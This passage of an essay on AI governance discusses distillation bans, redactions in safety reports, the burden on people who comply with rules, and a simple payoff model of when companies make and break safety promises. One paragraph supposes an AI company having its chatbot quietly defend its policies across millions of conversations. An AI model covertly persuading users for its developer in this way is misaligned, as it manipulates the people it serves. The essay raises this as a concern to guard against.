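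OpenAI might object that rule 1 is too narrow, because a strong general-purpose copy could learn to hack even if nobody trained it to. If Larch has good evidence of this, it should extend the safety rule to every strong copy and require tests before release. It would then have to refuse a licence even to a rich customer whose copy failed them. If a company is unwilling to do that, it is probably right to list the restriction under competition.

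Honesty could also somewhat reduce compliance with Larch's rules. Some researchers have called forbidden distillation "stealing", and people may feel less guilty about breaking a rule if Larch says it protects income than if Larch mentions safety. Larch can partly make up for this with detection and reasonably priced licences, since large-scale copying passes through its own servers. It can't watch what people do with a dangerous model on their own computers, so it most needs to protect the credibility of the safety rule.

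### Reasons that can't be published, and reasons nobody should trust

Some explanations would help the people a rule is meant to stop. A developer can't list the exact questions about a virus that its filters block, because an attacker could learn from the list what matters. But the developer can usually name the type of danger and the people at risk, then show the details to a reviewer who can judge them.

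But secrecy, like distillation bans, can have both safety and commercial motives. Anthropic says that some of the information it withholds could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It described the cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is certainly a commercial reason, and it could also be a safety reason if faster rivals are more dangerous. A company should label each redaction as either safety or commercial, and let the reviewer record any disagreement. Readers could then question the secrecy of a staffing figure while accepting that instructions for making a weapon have to stay secret.

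Explaining rules can also turn into public relations. When Scottish police added a checklist of messages to their roadside stops, drivers' opinions didn't improve, but a more skilful company might win people over without deserving it. Feldman warns that a government that depends on goodwill may resort to manipulation and may present itself as more trustworthy than it is. An AI company could do this in a way no government has been able to, by having its chatbot quietly defend its policies in millions of conversations. A developer should have its models explain a rule when they refuse a request or when a user asks, and otherwise not bring it up.

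A good explanation also includes a claim that outsiders could show to be false. A reviewer could check the claim that "no employee used this model for ordinary work before outside testing had finished," whereas "we take safety seriously" is too vague to disprove.

### The burden on people who comply

Voluntary compliance also creates burdens, and Feldman worries mainly that they fall on the conscientious. Suppose two law firms each use a model to help produce 1,000 documents a month, and a proper check takes 15 minutes for each document. The firm that follows the rule spends 250 hours a month on checks, while its rival skips them and can charge less.

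An honest firm may stop doing its checks if it comes to believe that everyone else skips them, even if that belief is wrong. Feldman cites estimates that between 25 and 62 per cent of participants in cooperation experiments are conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do. So a developer that persuades people to comply also needs a way to find out whether they do. Feldman accepts that this monitoring reduces the savings that make trust attractive.

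Other conscientious people restrict themselves more than a rule requires because they are unsure what it means. A programmer who abandons a harmless experiment for fear of breaking a vague clause loses its benefits without making anyone safer. Specific limits, such as Larch's limit of 10,000 answers, help because she can see what she is allowed to do.

Feldman also expects informal punishment to replace formal punishment. A researcher whose colleagues call her a thief on social media gets no hearing or appeal, and the damage may bear no relation to what she did. If a violation could seriously hurt someone, a developer or a government should enforce the rule formally rather than rely on conscience and gossip.

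### Punishing broken promises without discouraging new ones

Critics who punish companies for breaking safety promises may discourage them from making any. In experiments on consumers, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz (2009), in *Corporate Hypocrisy*, found that people saw more hypocrisy in a firm that stated its standards before they learned of its bad conduct than in one that stated them afterwards. This suggests that a company that expects to fall short of its standards would seem less hypocritical if it waited until afterwards to state them.

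Researchers who study organisations disagree about whether stating ideals helps an organisation live up to them. In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), Nils Brunsson argued that organisations face demands they can't all meet, and satisfy some with talk and others with action. On this view, a statement about safety can make safe conduct less likely because it relieves the pressure to act. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), which is about corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued more hopefully that announcing ideals a company doesn't yet meet can help it improve, because its staff and critics can then hold it to them.

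Anthropic's promise to pause fits both the view that talk replaces action and the view that talk leads to it, since the promise encouraged rivals to write safety frameworks before Anthropic dropped it. Which one happens probably depends on whether anyone can use the company's words against it. A measurable promise that an outsider checks is more likely to change conduct than a statement of values.

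A little arithmetic shows how to punish broken promises without encouraging silence. Suppose a company gains goodwill G from making a promise, has a probability p of breaking it, and loses L if it does. If it promises nothing, it loses N. It does better to promise when

G − pL > −N.

With invented figures of £10 million for G, 30 per cent for p and £40 million for L, the left side is 10 − 12 = −2, so the company stays silent if silence costs nothing. If critics criticised broken promises less harshly and L fell to £20 million, the left side would become 10 − 6 = 4 and the company would make its promise. But it would also have less reason to keep the promise, since it would break it whenever keeping it cost more than £20 million. If p rose above 50 per cent as a result, the promise would be more likely to be broken than kept, and the company would again do better to stay silent.

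Critics do better to raise N, the cost of staying silent. If silence costs the company £5 million in lost customers or bad publicity, it prefers to promise even when L is £40 million, because losing £2 million is better than losing £5 million. The Future of Life Institute's index raises N by giving a failing grade to companies that have published no safety framework. Large customers could do the same by refusing to buy from a developer that won't say how it tests its models.

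Developers can lower the risk of breaking their word by stating clearly what they are promising. A safety framework should separate what the company will do regardless of its rivals, what it will do only if they do the same, and what it hopes to do. Critics could then reserve their harshest judgment for breaches of the unconditional promises, and check whether the conditions attached to the conditional promises were met.
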